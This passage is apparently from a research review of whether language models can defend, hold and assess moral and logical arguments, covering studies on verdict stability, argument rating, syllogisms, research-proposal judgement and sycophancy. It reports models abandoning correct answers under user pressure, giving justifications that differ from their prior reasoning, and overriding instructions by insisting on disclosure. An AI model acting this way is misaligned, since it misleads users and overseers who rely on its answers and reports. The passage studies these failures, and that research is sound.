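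Models have often failed the second half of this test. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Joshua May, a philosopher on Haas's team, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

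### Defending a verdict and holding it

Two September 2026 studies by the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam tested the same nine models for competence. One examined whether the models can defend their moral verdicts, and the other examined whether they keep those verdicts when nothing relevant has changed.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave the models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer. After a model reached a verdict, a second model identified the type of argument the first had used, such as an appeal to consequences, and asked the critical questions that philosophers associate with that type. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then scored the replies on whether their claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether the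 defence had failed, and people settled the rest.

The models did well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that a defence partly meets the standard. At least one part of the defence failed in 18.2% of the 6,778 assessments, and two models accounted for about two thirds of these failures. Models usually failed by weakening a claim under questioning without withdrawing it. Only 2.1% of the assessments found that a model had contradicted itself or abandoned its argument.

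Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong version of the facsimile hypothesis is false for these dilemmas, because a process that only imitated reasoning should have failed when someone questioned the individual steps. This is reasonable evidence against crude imitation. But a barrister can answer every question about her client's case without believing any of it, so a model's good defence of its verdict doesn't show that it reached the verdict for the reasons it gives.

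Another of their results strengthens this worry. They compared each model's justification with the reasoning it had written beforehand, or with a summary of that reasoning where the developer released only a summary. They excluded GPT-5.4 because its reasoning was encrypted. The types of argument in the reasoning and the justification differed in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the arguments in the reasoning and about 16% in the justifications. Models may therefore sometimes defend a verdict with an argument that played little part in reaching it.

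Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put the models in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to act at once. In another, a model decides whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to answer a customer's question about data policy directly or send a link. The researchers wrote each case in five wordings at each of five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In a further 1,000 runs per case, they added information that made one option clearly right.

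They gave each model four scores. Stability (S) is high if rewording makes no difference, and monotonicity (M) is high if the verdicts move in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise. Decisiveness (D) is high if repeated runs give the same verdict. The last score, P, is 1 if the model always chooses the right option in the clear cases and 0 if it does no better than chance. The overall score is

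C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4)

with a negative P counted as zero. A model that fails completely on any of the four therefore scores zero overall. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 on the first three in the data-policy case. But its P was 0.43, meaning that it chose correctly in about 71% of the clear cases, which gives an overall score of 0.81. It was so attached to transparency that it insisted on disclosing details even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link.

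| Model | Average score for defending verdicts | Average C for holding them | Largest effect of rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 88 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.61 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.61 | 77 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 46 |
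| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 73 |

GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts better than the other models did, but it was the worst at sticking to them. A change of wording could move Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost never choosing an option to almost always choosing it. Success in one job didn't predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak but 0.21 on the question about data policy.

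These results are bad, but they don't show that the models ignored reasons. Monotonicity was below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little and 2% of the time when it would have taken half the customer's pension. The rewording effects came from cases where both options were defensible. When reasons are evenly balanced, something trivial can tip a person's decision too, and choosing differently on another day isn't obviously irrational. The errors in the clear cases are more damaging because the reasons in those cases favoured one option.

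Libert and colleagues offer two explanations of the instability. A model may have a consistent way of deciding that the wording partly hides, or it may have no such method, and its verdicts may just depend on the wording. They say their data fit both explanations. One could test between them by rewriting every case in a standard form before the model decides, or by having the model list the relevant facts first, and then checking whether its verdicts become stable.

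### What behaviour could settle

Several claims in this dispute are predictions about behaviour, even if their authors present them as conclusions about what models are. Keshet says a model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two. We could test this by showing a model both statements and seeing whether it withdraws one or explains the difference, and then whether it applies its explanation to a third promise. If models have no sensitivity to norms of inference, as Sambrotta claims, they shouldn't be able to tell a valid argument from a similarly worded fallacy.

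Behaviour can also show whether the reason a model gives for a decision is the one that led to it. If the model says it won't recommend the upgrade because the customer is confused, we can rewrite the case so that the customer is clear-headed, change nothing else, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the model still refuses, it may have another reason, so researchers would need to vary other possible reasons too. Evidence from inside the network would help researchers choose between explanations that predict the same answers.

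If a model passed all these tests, Sambrotta, Keshet and Sekatskaya would still disagree about what "responding" means, though they would agree about everything the model did. Sambrotta would call its answers simulations, because he holds that no behaviour, however sophisticated, can establish that a speaker has taken on a commitment. Keshet could say that the answers meant nothing to the model itself. Sekatskaya would say that the model had responded to reasons all along.

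Which meaning we should use depends on what we want to know. Hart's question about capacities concerns only what someone was able to do. If we ask it about a model, a reliable pattern of recognising reasons and acting on them provides much of the answer. Blaming the model also treats it as answerable for what it said. If Brandom is right, people give one another this status, and we would have to examine our own practices as well as the model to find out whether it has it.

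## How well language models tell strong arguments from weak ones

A model that abandons correct answers when users object may be unable to recognise the flaws in their objections, or it may be able to recognise them but give in anyway. One way to find out is to ask it to judge arguments when nobody is pressing it to agree. This tests receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, without that pressure, which is one of the things most likely to hide it.

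To test whether a language model can tell strong arguments from weak ones, researchers need a standard for which arguments are good. They can use the rules of logic for a logic puzzle, but for most other arguments they have to rely on experts, who often disagree.

### Rating critiques of philosophical positions

Nobody knows how to settle whether utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, is the best moral theory. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) suggests that we can still agree on which arguments about it are good. For example, a utilitarian can admit that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being, and an opponent can accept that this hardly matters if someone is defending the theory only for finite cases.

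One dataset pairs texts that defend a position with 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models. The texts come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several questions, such as how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target, and then gave it an overall score.

One of the positions is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone with no moral views could accept it. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique,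 the "ought" is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. Its reply included the point that the first premise describes what someone believes, which is why the critique fails, but still attributed "a well-known fallacy" to the argument. The fallacy is real, but this premise doesn't commit it. A model can therefore give a fallacy's name and the usual explanation of it, and still misapply it. The reply also reads like competent philosophy, so the facsimile problem arises for judging arguments as well as for moral verdicts.

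Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes, but of a fairly typical kind, in which it reaches a conclusion without thinking much. Showing a model some rated examples beforehand made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

The researchers compared models using pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that put a pair in the wrong order received a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's two scores, so confusing an excellent critique with a terrible one brought a larger penalty than confusing two mediocre ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Since guessing gets about half the pairs wrong, GPT-5 must have got a little under a quarter wrong, weighting each pair by the difference in scores. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, the older GPT-4o scored 0.146, and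 a few small models did no better than guessing.

This measure gives a model credit for ranking critiques correctly, even if its scores are far too high. Claude Opus 4 would have received no penalty for the pair about Aunt Dahlia if it had given the good critique 0.95. The ranking may be enough for someone deciding which of two objections to take more seriously, but a model deciding whether an objection is good enough to change its answer also has to identify the bad one as worthless.

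By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, models are now scored by the correlation between their overall ratings and the experts'. This score also doesn't change if a model rates every critique higher by the same amount. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the best models are still well below the highest score they could reasonably get, but expect them to start approaching it in about a year.

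### How far the raters agreed

The ratings treated as correct in this dataset are largely the opinion of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other experts rated only some of them. On 209 critiques that Cooper and a colleague, Caspar Oesterheld, had both rated by 2025, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by a weighted average of 0.139. GPT-5's differed by 0.208, about 50% more.

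To find out why experts disagreed, four of them independently rated the same 52 critiques (two others rated part of the set) and then discussed the results for seven or eight hours. They were to change a rating only because of something about the argument, not because others disagreed. By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. Most had arisen because people read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Three stayed large, including one about how compelling a thought experiment was.

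The raters largely agreed about how strong one critique was, although they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This fits the idea that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions, but it is only one case. The raters were also a small group with overlapping interests, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Their agreement shows that they share a standard, but not necessarily that the standard is right.

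Disagreement also limits how well any model can do. Even a perfect judge of arguments wouldn't reproduce a human rater's slips and arbitrary choices between 0.4 and 0.5. Cooper and colleagues estimate that such a judge would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA.

One way to avoid relying on experts is to check whether a model is consistent. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that two claims are both true, it shouldn't give either of them a 20% chance. A second test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index contains 567 checked constraints like this, and the best models still fall well short of full consistency. Inconsistency is good evidence of bad reasoning, but a model could be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything, so consistency tests can't replace judgements about which arguments are good.

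### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Logic provides a firmer standard. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not any of them are true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested whether models can judge validity without being influenced by how believable the conclusion is. One of their arguments runs:

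- All canines are cats.
- All canines are dogs.
- Therefore, some dogs are cats.

This argument is valid, on the traditional assumption that canines exist, although its conclusion is absurd. The argument "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises.

They wrote 1,280 arguments of this sort, covering all 64 types of syllogism, and tested ten open models. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two models, both when they had to answer at once and when they could write out their reasoning first.

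| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

When they answered at once, both models rejected about two in five valid arguments with false conclusions, but they weren't judging by believability alone. A model's discrimination score is how often it called valid arguments valid minus how often it called invalid ones valid. Among arguments with false conclusions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.59 when answering at once and 0.93 with reasoning. Among those with true conclusions, it scored 0.68 and 0.85. It could therefore tell valid arguments from invalid ones even when their conclusions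 were equally believable, though answering at once partly masked this ability. People also reject some valid arguments with false conclusions, and we don't conclude from this that they can't follow an argument.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. At each step of processing a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for arguments the model labeled valid and those it labeled invalid, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and pushing the model's state along it should make the model more likely to answer "valid". They found a direction for truth in the same way, using the model's labels of single statements as true or false.

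The directions for validity and truth were similar, scoring between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction scored only about 0.1 when compared with a direction for whether one word names a broader category than another. Pushing a model towards "true" could make it call an invalid argument valid. Models in which the validity and truth directions were closer also showed more bias, and adjusting the internal states to separate the two directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

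This is good evidence that believability affected the verdicts on validity rather than merely correlating with them. But when the models wrote out their reasoning, most of the bias disappeared even though the directions remained similar, so the overlap probably isn't enough to cause mistakes by itself. These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, so the accuracy figures probably understate what the leading models can do now.

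### Listing moral considerations

MoReBench is a collection of moral dilemmas by Chiu and colleagues. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer considers everyone who might be affected. When models discussed the dilemmas in their own words, the best met only about 60 to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that it is odd to compare the models' answers with these lists, because the philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models wrote one answer.

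Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained 83.6% to 89.0% of what was in the human lists. They also included many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. On another 100 cases, chosen because the human lists seemed to contain the most unique points, Zhu and Lazar still counted more than twice as many points that appeared only in a model's list as points that appeared only in a human list.

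These results show that models know a great deal about what matters morally. They are weaker evidence that models can tell good moral arguments from bad ones. The score counts how many of the philosophers' points a model lists but doesn't penalize bad points, so a list of every consideration anyone has ever raised would get full marks. A test that uses only sound objections has the same weakness.

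Small models did nearly as well. LLaMA 3.2 3B captured 81.2%, and Mistral 7B captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The differences were much larger when the models wrote their own analyses. The four small models scored between 53.5% and 58.4% on that task, and the three leading ones between 68.2% and 71.9%. Writing an analysis requires choosing which considerations to discuss and relating them to one another, so it probably comes closer to weighing reasons than writing a list does.

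Zhu and Lazar argue that even these lower scores are partly due to the criteria. They judged that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's own rule about generality, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Their complaint is fair, since the original test made models look worse than they are. But a more generous standard for which points an answer mentions still doesn't show whether the answer gave each point the right weight.

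### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to weighing reasons. Ten researchers who work on preventing harm from AI scored 135 research proposals in their field, all written by a language model. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system that can notice details such as delays can more easily defeat the software monitoring it. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

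At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The recorded discussions suggest some reasons. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal. Different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work accounted for 23%, and different weightings of criteria such as novelty and feasibility accounted for 21%. Discussion can correct a misreading, but there may be no right answer about how much novelty should count.

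The final test uses only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models scored between 41% and a little over half, which is compatible with guessing given so few pairs.

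Experts' disagreement explains only a little of this gap. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the researchers are equally good at spotting it and make their mistakes independently. They would agree 77% of the time if each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87% on the test, and a model that scored 60% would be choosing the better proposal about 64% of the time. Correcting for errors in the labels would therefore improve Fable 5's result slightly, but it would still be far behind the researchers.

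Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was measured under the same conditions, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would get about half of those right, so Fable 5 seems to have chosen proposals for a feature that the researchers disregarded or disliked.

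The models were probably misled by how directly a proposal answered its question. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to concentrate on this, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these 18 pairs. This suggests that the question kept the models from using some of their ability to judge the proposals, though 18 pairs are too few to say how much.

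Letting Fable 5 reason more also raised its score, from 48% to 60%. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Being good at other tasks didn't obviously help. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE.

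A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a proper chance to judge the proposals. By the commenter's calculation, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. The objection seems right, and it affects both figures. Ten minutes is long enough for a first impression, so the test measures whether models share experts' first impressions, slightly improved by discussion. We don't know what the researchers or the model would have concluded after a day's work.

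### Length, order and wording

A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as BERT did when it relied on shared words to decide whether one statement followed from another. In the collection of philosophical critiques, those written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. As Cooper and colleagues warn, a model could therefore do quite well by favouring long critiques in the researchers' style, without assessing the arguments. One test would be to rewrite the critiques so that strong and weak ones had similar lengths and styles, and see whether the models' scores fell.

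The effect of order is easier to check. Baig and colleagues showed each pair of proposals in both orders and found that swapping them could change the probability a model gave to its preferred proposal by as much as 25 percentage points. The models with the largest changes also tended to have the lowest scores. Averaging over both orders removes the direct advantage of coming first, but a model influenced by position is presumably less responsive to the content of the proposals.

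Examples can introduce other shortcuts. When models saw some of the researchers' earlier preferences, their explanations often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules might help a model predict a researcher's choice without helping it judge whether the proposal was any good.

Irrelevant details also affect models' moral judgements. Shaw and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Lazar, found that incidental emotional context could shift models' verdicts by more than 30%, even in cases that weren't very ambiguous.

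The moral study also used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to decide which criteria an answer met. Zhu and Lazar found that when a philosopher and a model had made the same moral point in different words, this judge was less likely to mark the philosopher's version as met. They attribute this to the way the human criteria were written. The judge could also be biased towards the way models write, and if so, it may have favoured the models' lists as well. A compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.131 on ranking philosophical critiques, which is closer to the score for guessing than to GPT-5's score. Recognising that two sentences make the same point is easier, but people should check some of the figures.

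### Checkable answers and open-ended judgement

Models do much better when a question has a definite answer. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about what to do when someone can predict your behaviour. The questions are difficult and most are original, but Fable 5 got 98% of them right. In the same index, the best models score well below the maximum when they rate arguments about philosophy.

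Writing out reasoning seems to follow the same pattern. It removed most of the bias in judging syllogisms, but in 2025 settings that gave models extra time to think made little difference to how they ranked philosophical critiques. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because developers train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Another possible explanation is that models such as Claude Opus 4 already wrote several paragraphs before giving a score without the extra time, so they had less to gain from it.

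Models' research judgement isn't always poor either. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, another program ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, although the margin of error is wide. In this test, a bad idea soon produces a bad result, so the model can try something else. TASTE gives no such feedback, so a model has to judge in advance which idea is promising.

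The two tests also define success differently. Sherburn scored what the experiments achieved, whereas Baig and colleagues scored agreement with researchers' opinions. Perhaps the researchers are wrong about which proposals would succeed, and the models' choices in TASTE are better than they look. Carrying out both proposals in some of the 92 pairs would help settle this.

Some evidence suggests that choosing what to work on is a separate weakness. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. The study is about producing ideas rather than judging them, though both presumably draw on some of the same abilities.

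Whether a model could have recognised a bad argument depends largely on the kind of argument. If it accepts an invalid syllogism from a user but reliably rejected similar ones when nobody was pressing it, we have good reason to think that it had the capacity and that something in the conversation interfered with its use. If it praises a mediocre research plan, it may simply be unable to tell. Philosophical critiques fall in between, since the best models recognise many of the weak ones but still make mistakes that experts would not.

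## How often language models give way to bad objections

A model that recognises a bad argument in a test may still accept it from a user. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask a model a question, challenge its answer if it is correct, and ask again. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses the term "unsupported yielding" for cases where the model then abandons its answer for no good reason. This is a form of sycophancy, which means accommodating a user's beliefs or wishes too much.

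In experiments from 2023 and 2024, Laban and colleagues found that models often changed their answers when a user only asked "Are you sure?". Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer well-written answers that agree with them. According to Yang, Zehr and colleagues in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), this finding led many researchers to think that training on human ratings makes models give way.

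"Are you sure?" contains no argument, so these experiments don't test whether bad arguments persuade models. The question also conveys that the user disagrees, which may be enough to make a model back down.

### Arguments for the wrong answer

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of someone disagreeing. They told a model to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They then asked the model the same question in a fresh conversation. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, saying only that "this reasoning supports another choice as correct", and asked again. Nobody claimed to believe the argument or told the model that it had made a mistake.

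The 2,052 questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. In a second version of the challenge, the researchers also told the model that it had produced the reasoning itself in an earlier session. The table gives each model's flip rate for both versions.

| Model | Anonymous argument (%) | Argument attributed to the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
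| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments changed 48.4% of the answers and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2%, although the two smaller Qwen models were about ten percentage points more likely to give in to the longest arguments. A ten-sentence argument should be either more convincing than a single sentence or easier to find a mistake in. Since both lengths changed about the same share of answers, many of the changes probably had little to do with the details of the argument.

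The subject mattered much more. Averaged over all models and versions of the challenge, the flip rate was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. A model can check a sum, but it is easy to make a plausible case for the other side of a moral dispute, and the official answer may itself be debatable.

Attributing the argument to the model itself raised the flip rate in all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This isn't obviously irrational, because if you learn that you reached a different answer to the same question yesterday, you have some reason to doubt today's answer. But that is a reason to check the argument, and checking it should reveal the mistake. The attribution was also misleading, because the model had argued for the wrong answer only because it was told to.

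Refusing to write bad arguments did not protect a model from accepting them. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 41.3% of the arguments, more than any other model, but gave in to nearly all of those it did write. GPT-5.1 refused almost none and kept most of its answers.

Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these figures may understate how well the models can resist bad objections. They also included no sound objections for comparison, so we can't calculate how well the models distinguish sound objections from bad ones. Llama 3.1 8B may revise its answer whatever the objection, and Qwen3.5 35B's low flip rate may be partly due to a tendency to keep its answer even when an objection is sound.

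### Contested questions

On some questions, changing one's answer isn't clearly a mistake. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, before and after showing them three to seven short arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 3 of the 30 questions at first, and to 13 after reading the arguments. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with 1 of 30 statements at first, and with 17 when the conversation made it appear that it had already accepted each argument.

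Arguments had much less effect when Cisneros-Velarde swapped in lists from a different question. Llama 3.3 70B then answered yes to only 2 questions. He concludes that the content of the arguments changed the answers, and that sycophancy can't consistently explain the effect.

The swap does show that the models weren't agreeing with just anything. But a list of arguments for one side also reveals which answer the user probably wants, so replacing it with a list about another question removed that hint along with the reasons. A better comparison would keep the arguments on the same topic and side but make some of them bad.

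It is also unclear how far the models should have moved. The arguments were simple and familiar, and a large model could probably have listed them itself, along with the replies to them, so it would have learned very little from reading them again.

### Judging a rebuttal and receiving one

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) come closest to testing whether models that yield could have done better. They had eight models answer questions from five multiple-choice datasets, then paired each model's answer and reasoning with those of another model that disagreed. The first model was right in about half of the pairs.

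In one condition, the user's next message gave the rival answer and its reasoning, and the model had to choose a final answer. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers together and had to pick the more accurate one. Both conditions used the same arguments.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: conversation / side by side (%) | Wrong answers corrected: conversation / side by side (%) | Discrimination: conversation / side by side |
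|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5 / 22.3 | 45.6 / 41.1 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 / 13.4 | 49.0 / 39.7 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 / 16.3 | 48.1 / 39.7 | 0.27 / 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 / 56.1 | 80.3 / 73.6 | 0.14 / 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 / 35.7 | 46.6 / 54.5 | 0.20 / 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 / 43.4 | 91.6 / 69.7 | 0.11 / 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 / 25.7 | 80.6 / 55.6 | 0.31 / 0.30 |
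| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 / 35.5 | 89.1 / 71.3 | 0.22 / 0.36 |

Seven of the eight models abandoned more right answers when challenged in conversation than when shown the answer and the rebuttal side by side. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap: for at least 37 of every 100 right answers, it accepted a rebuttal in conversation that it rejected in the side-by-side comparison.

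This looks like an unused capacity. The model rejects the rebuttal without new information or coaching when the rebuttal is presented as one of two candidates rather than as a user's objection. The side-by-side condition removes something that may have been masking the capacity.

But the models also corrected more of their wrong answers in conversation. Six of the eight distinguished good rebuttals from bad ones about equally well in both conditions, and for these models a user's message mainly lowered the standard a rebuttal had to meet. They resemble a teacher who ranks essays in the same order whether or not the students are in the room, but passes more of them when the students are there. She could have failed the bad essays she passed, but by being stricter she would also have failed some good ones.

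Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout are different, because they were much worse at telling good rebuttals from bad ones in conversation. They are the clearest examples of models that had this ability but used it less when a user was involved.

Even a lower standard for accepting objections can do a lot of harm when a model is usually right. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a user disputes them all, and the rates in the table apply. In conversation, it would abandon about 21 right answers and correct about 5 wrong ones. In the side-by-side comparison, it would abandon about 12 and correct about 4.

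Kim and Khashabi also varied how the user objected. On average, the models abandoned 45.2% of their right answers when the user gave a full argument and 16.4% when a formal message gave only the rival answer, which suggests that they gave some weight to reasons. But they abandoned 75.7% when the user casually wrote "The answer should be C", with no argument. The change in tone therefore had a larger effect than adding an argument did, though some of these flips may be obedience rather than a change of view, because a model might read that sentence as an instruction to answer C.

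All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. The method is worth repeating with current models, because we can't tell from a flip rate alone whether a model would have rejected the same argument in another setting.

### Notes about the user

The challenge can also come from an earlier conversation, because many assistants can now write notes about a user and load them automatically in later sessions. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether notes from harmless exchanges affect how models judge a user's work.

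In some exchanges, a user who had lost a pet or a job asked for kindness. In others, a user complained that uncritical feedback had led to a setback such as a failed exam. Each time, the model wrote a note about the user. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems that the user claimed to have written.

Notes about kindness made some models more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of incorrect solutions, up from 22.0% without a note. It missed 26.2% of fallacies in users' arguments, up from 21.0%, and the newer Claude Fable 5 missed 24.2%, up from 18.7%. The effect on fallacies was statistically significant in three of the five Claude models. In all five, preference for the user's poem over a stronger one rose by 26 to 35 points.

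Notes about rigour had a much larger effect on how models assessed arguments. The five Claude models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments without a note, but four of them did so in 46% to 65% of cases when a note was included. GPT-5.6's assessments changed only slightly.

The models could evidently recognise most of the sound arguments as sound, since they did so without the note. A human reviewer who hears that an author wants tough criticism should look harder for mistakes, but she has no more reason than before to call a valid argument invalid. The kindness results are harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues counted a fallacy as missed if the reply didn't identify or criticise it. A model that noticed the fallacy and tactfully kept quiet would get the same score as one that never noticed.

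### Models that reason before replying

When a model has something to check, reasoning can stop it from giving way at all. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions and then had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. With reasoning off, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about well-known facts.

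The models gave way much more often on logic puzzles in which the user's answer was hard to refute. A user might insist, for example, that the Dane owns the dog. The models adopted the user's answer in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue ruled it out, and in 29.7% when they had to combine at least four clues to rule it out.

Most of these models gave in on puzzles they couldn't solve. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used each model's first answers in other conversations to work out which puzzles it could solve. On the harder puzzles, the models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. Someone who can't solve a puzzle has some reason to defer to a person who seems sure of the answer, although it would be better to admit not knowing.

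The researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. The models' rates of giving in on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. The extra reasoning helped mainly by letting them solve puzzles they had failed to solve before. The result is therefore better evidence of what the same weights can work out than of whether the models will stand up to users.

Models can also check their work in the reply itself. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged models on arithmetic problems, mostly with reasoning modes off. After four of the six civil challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody challenged it. Of the replies with calculations, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually didn't recalculate. When a fairly confident user stated the opposite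 answer, it gave in 98% of the time if it showed no working, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

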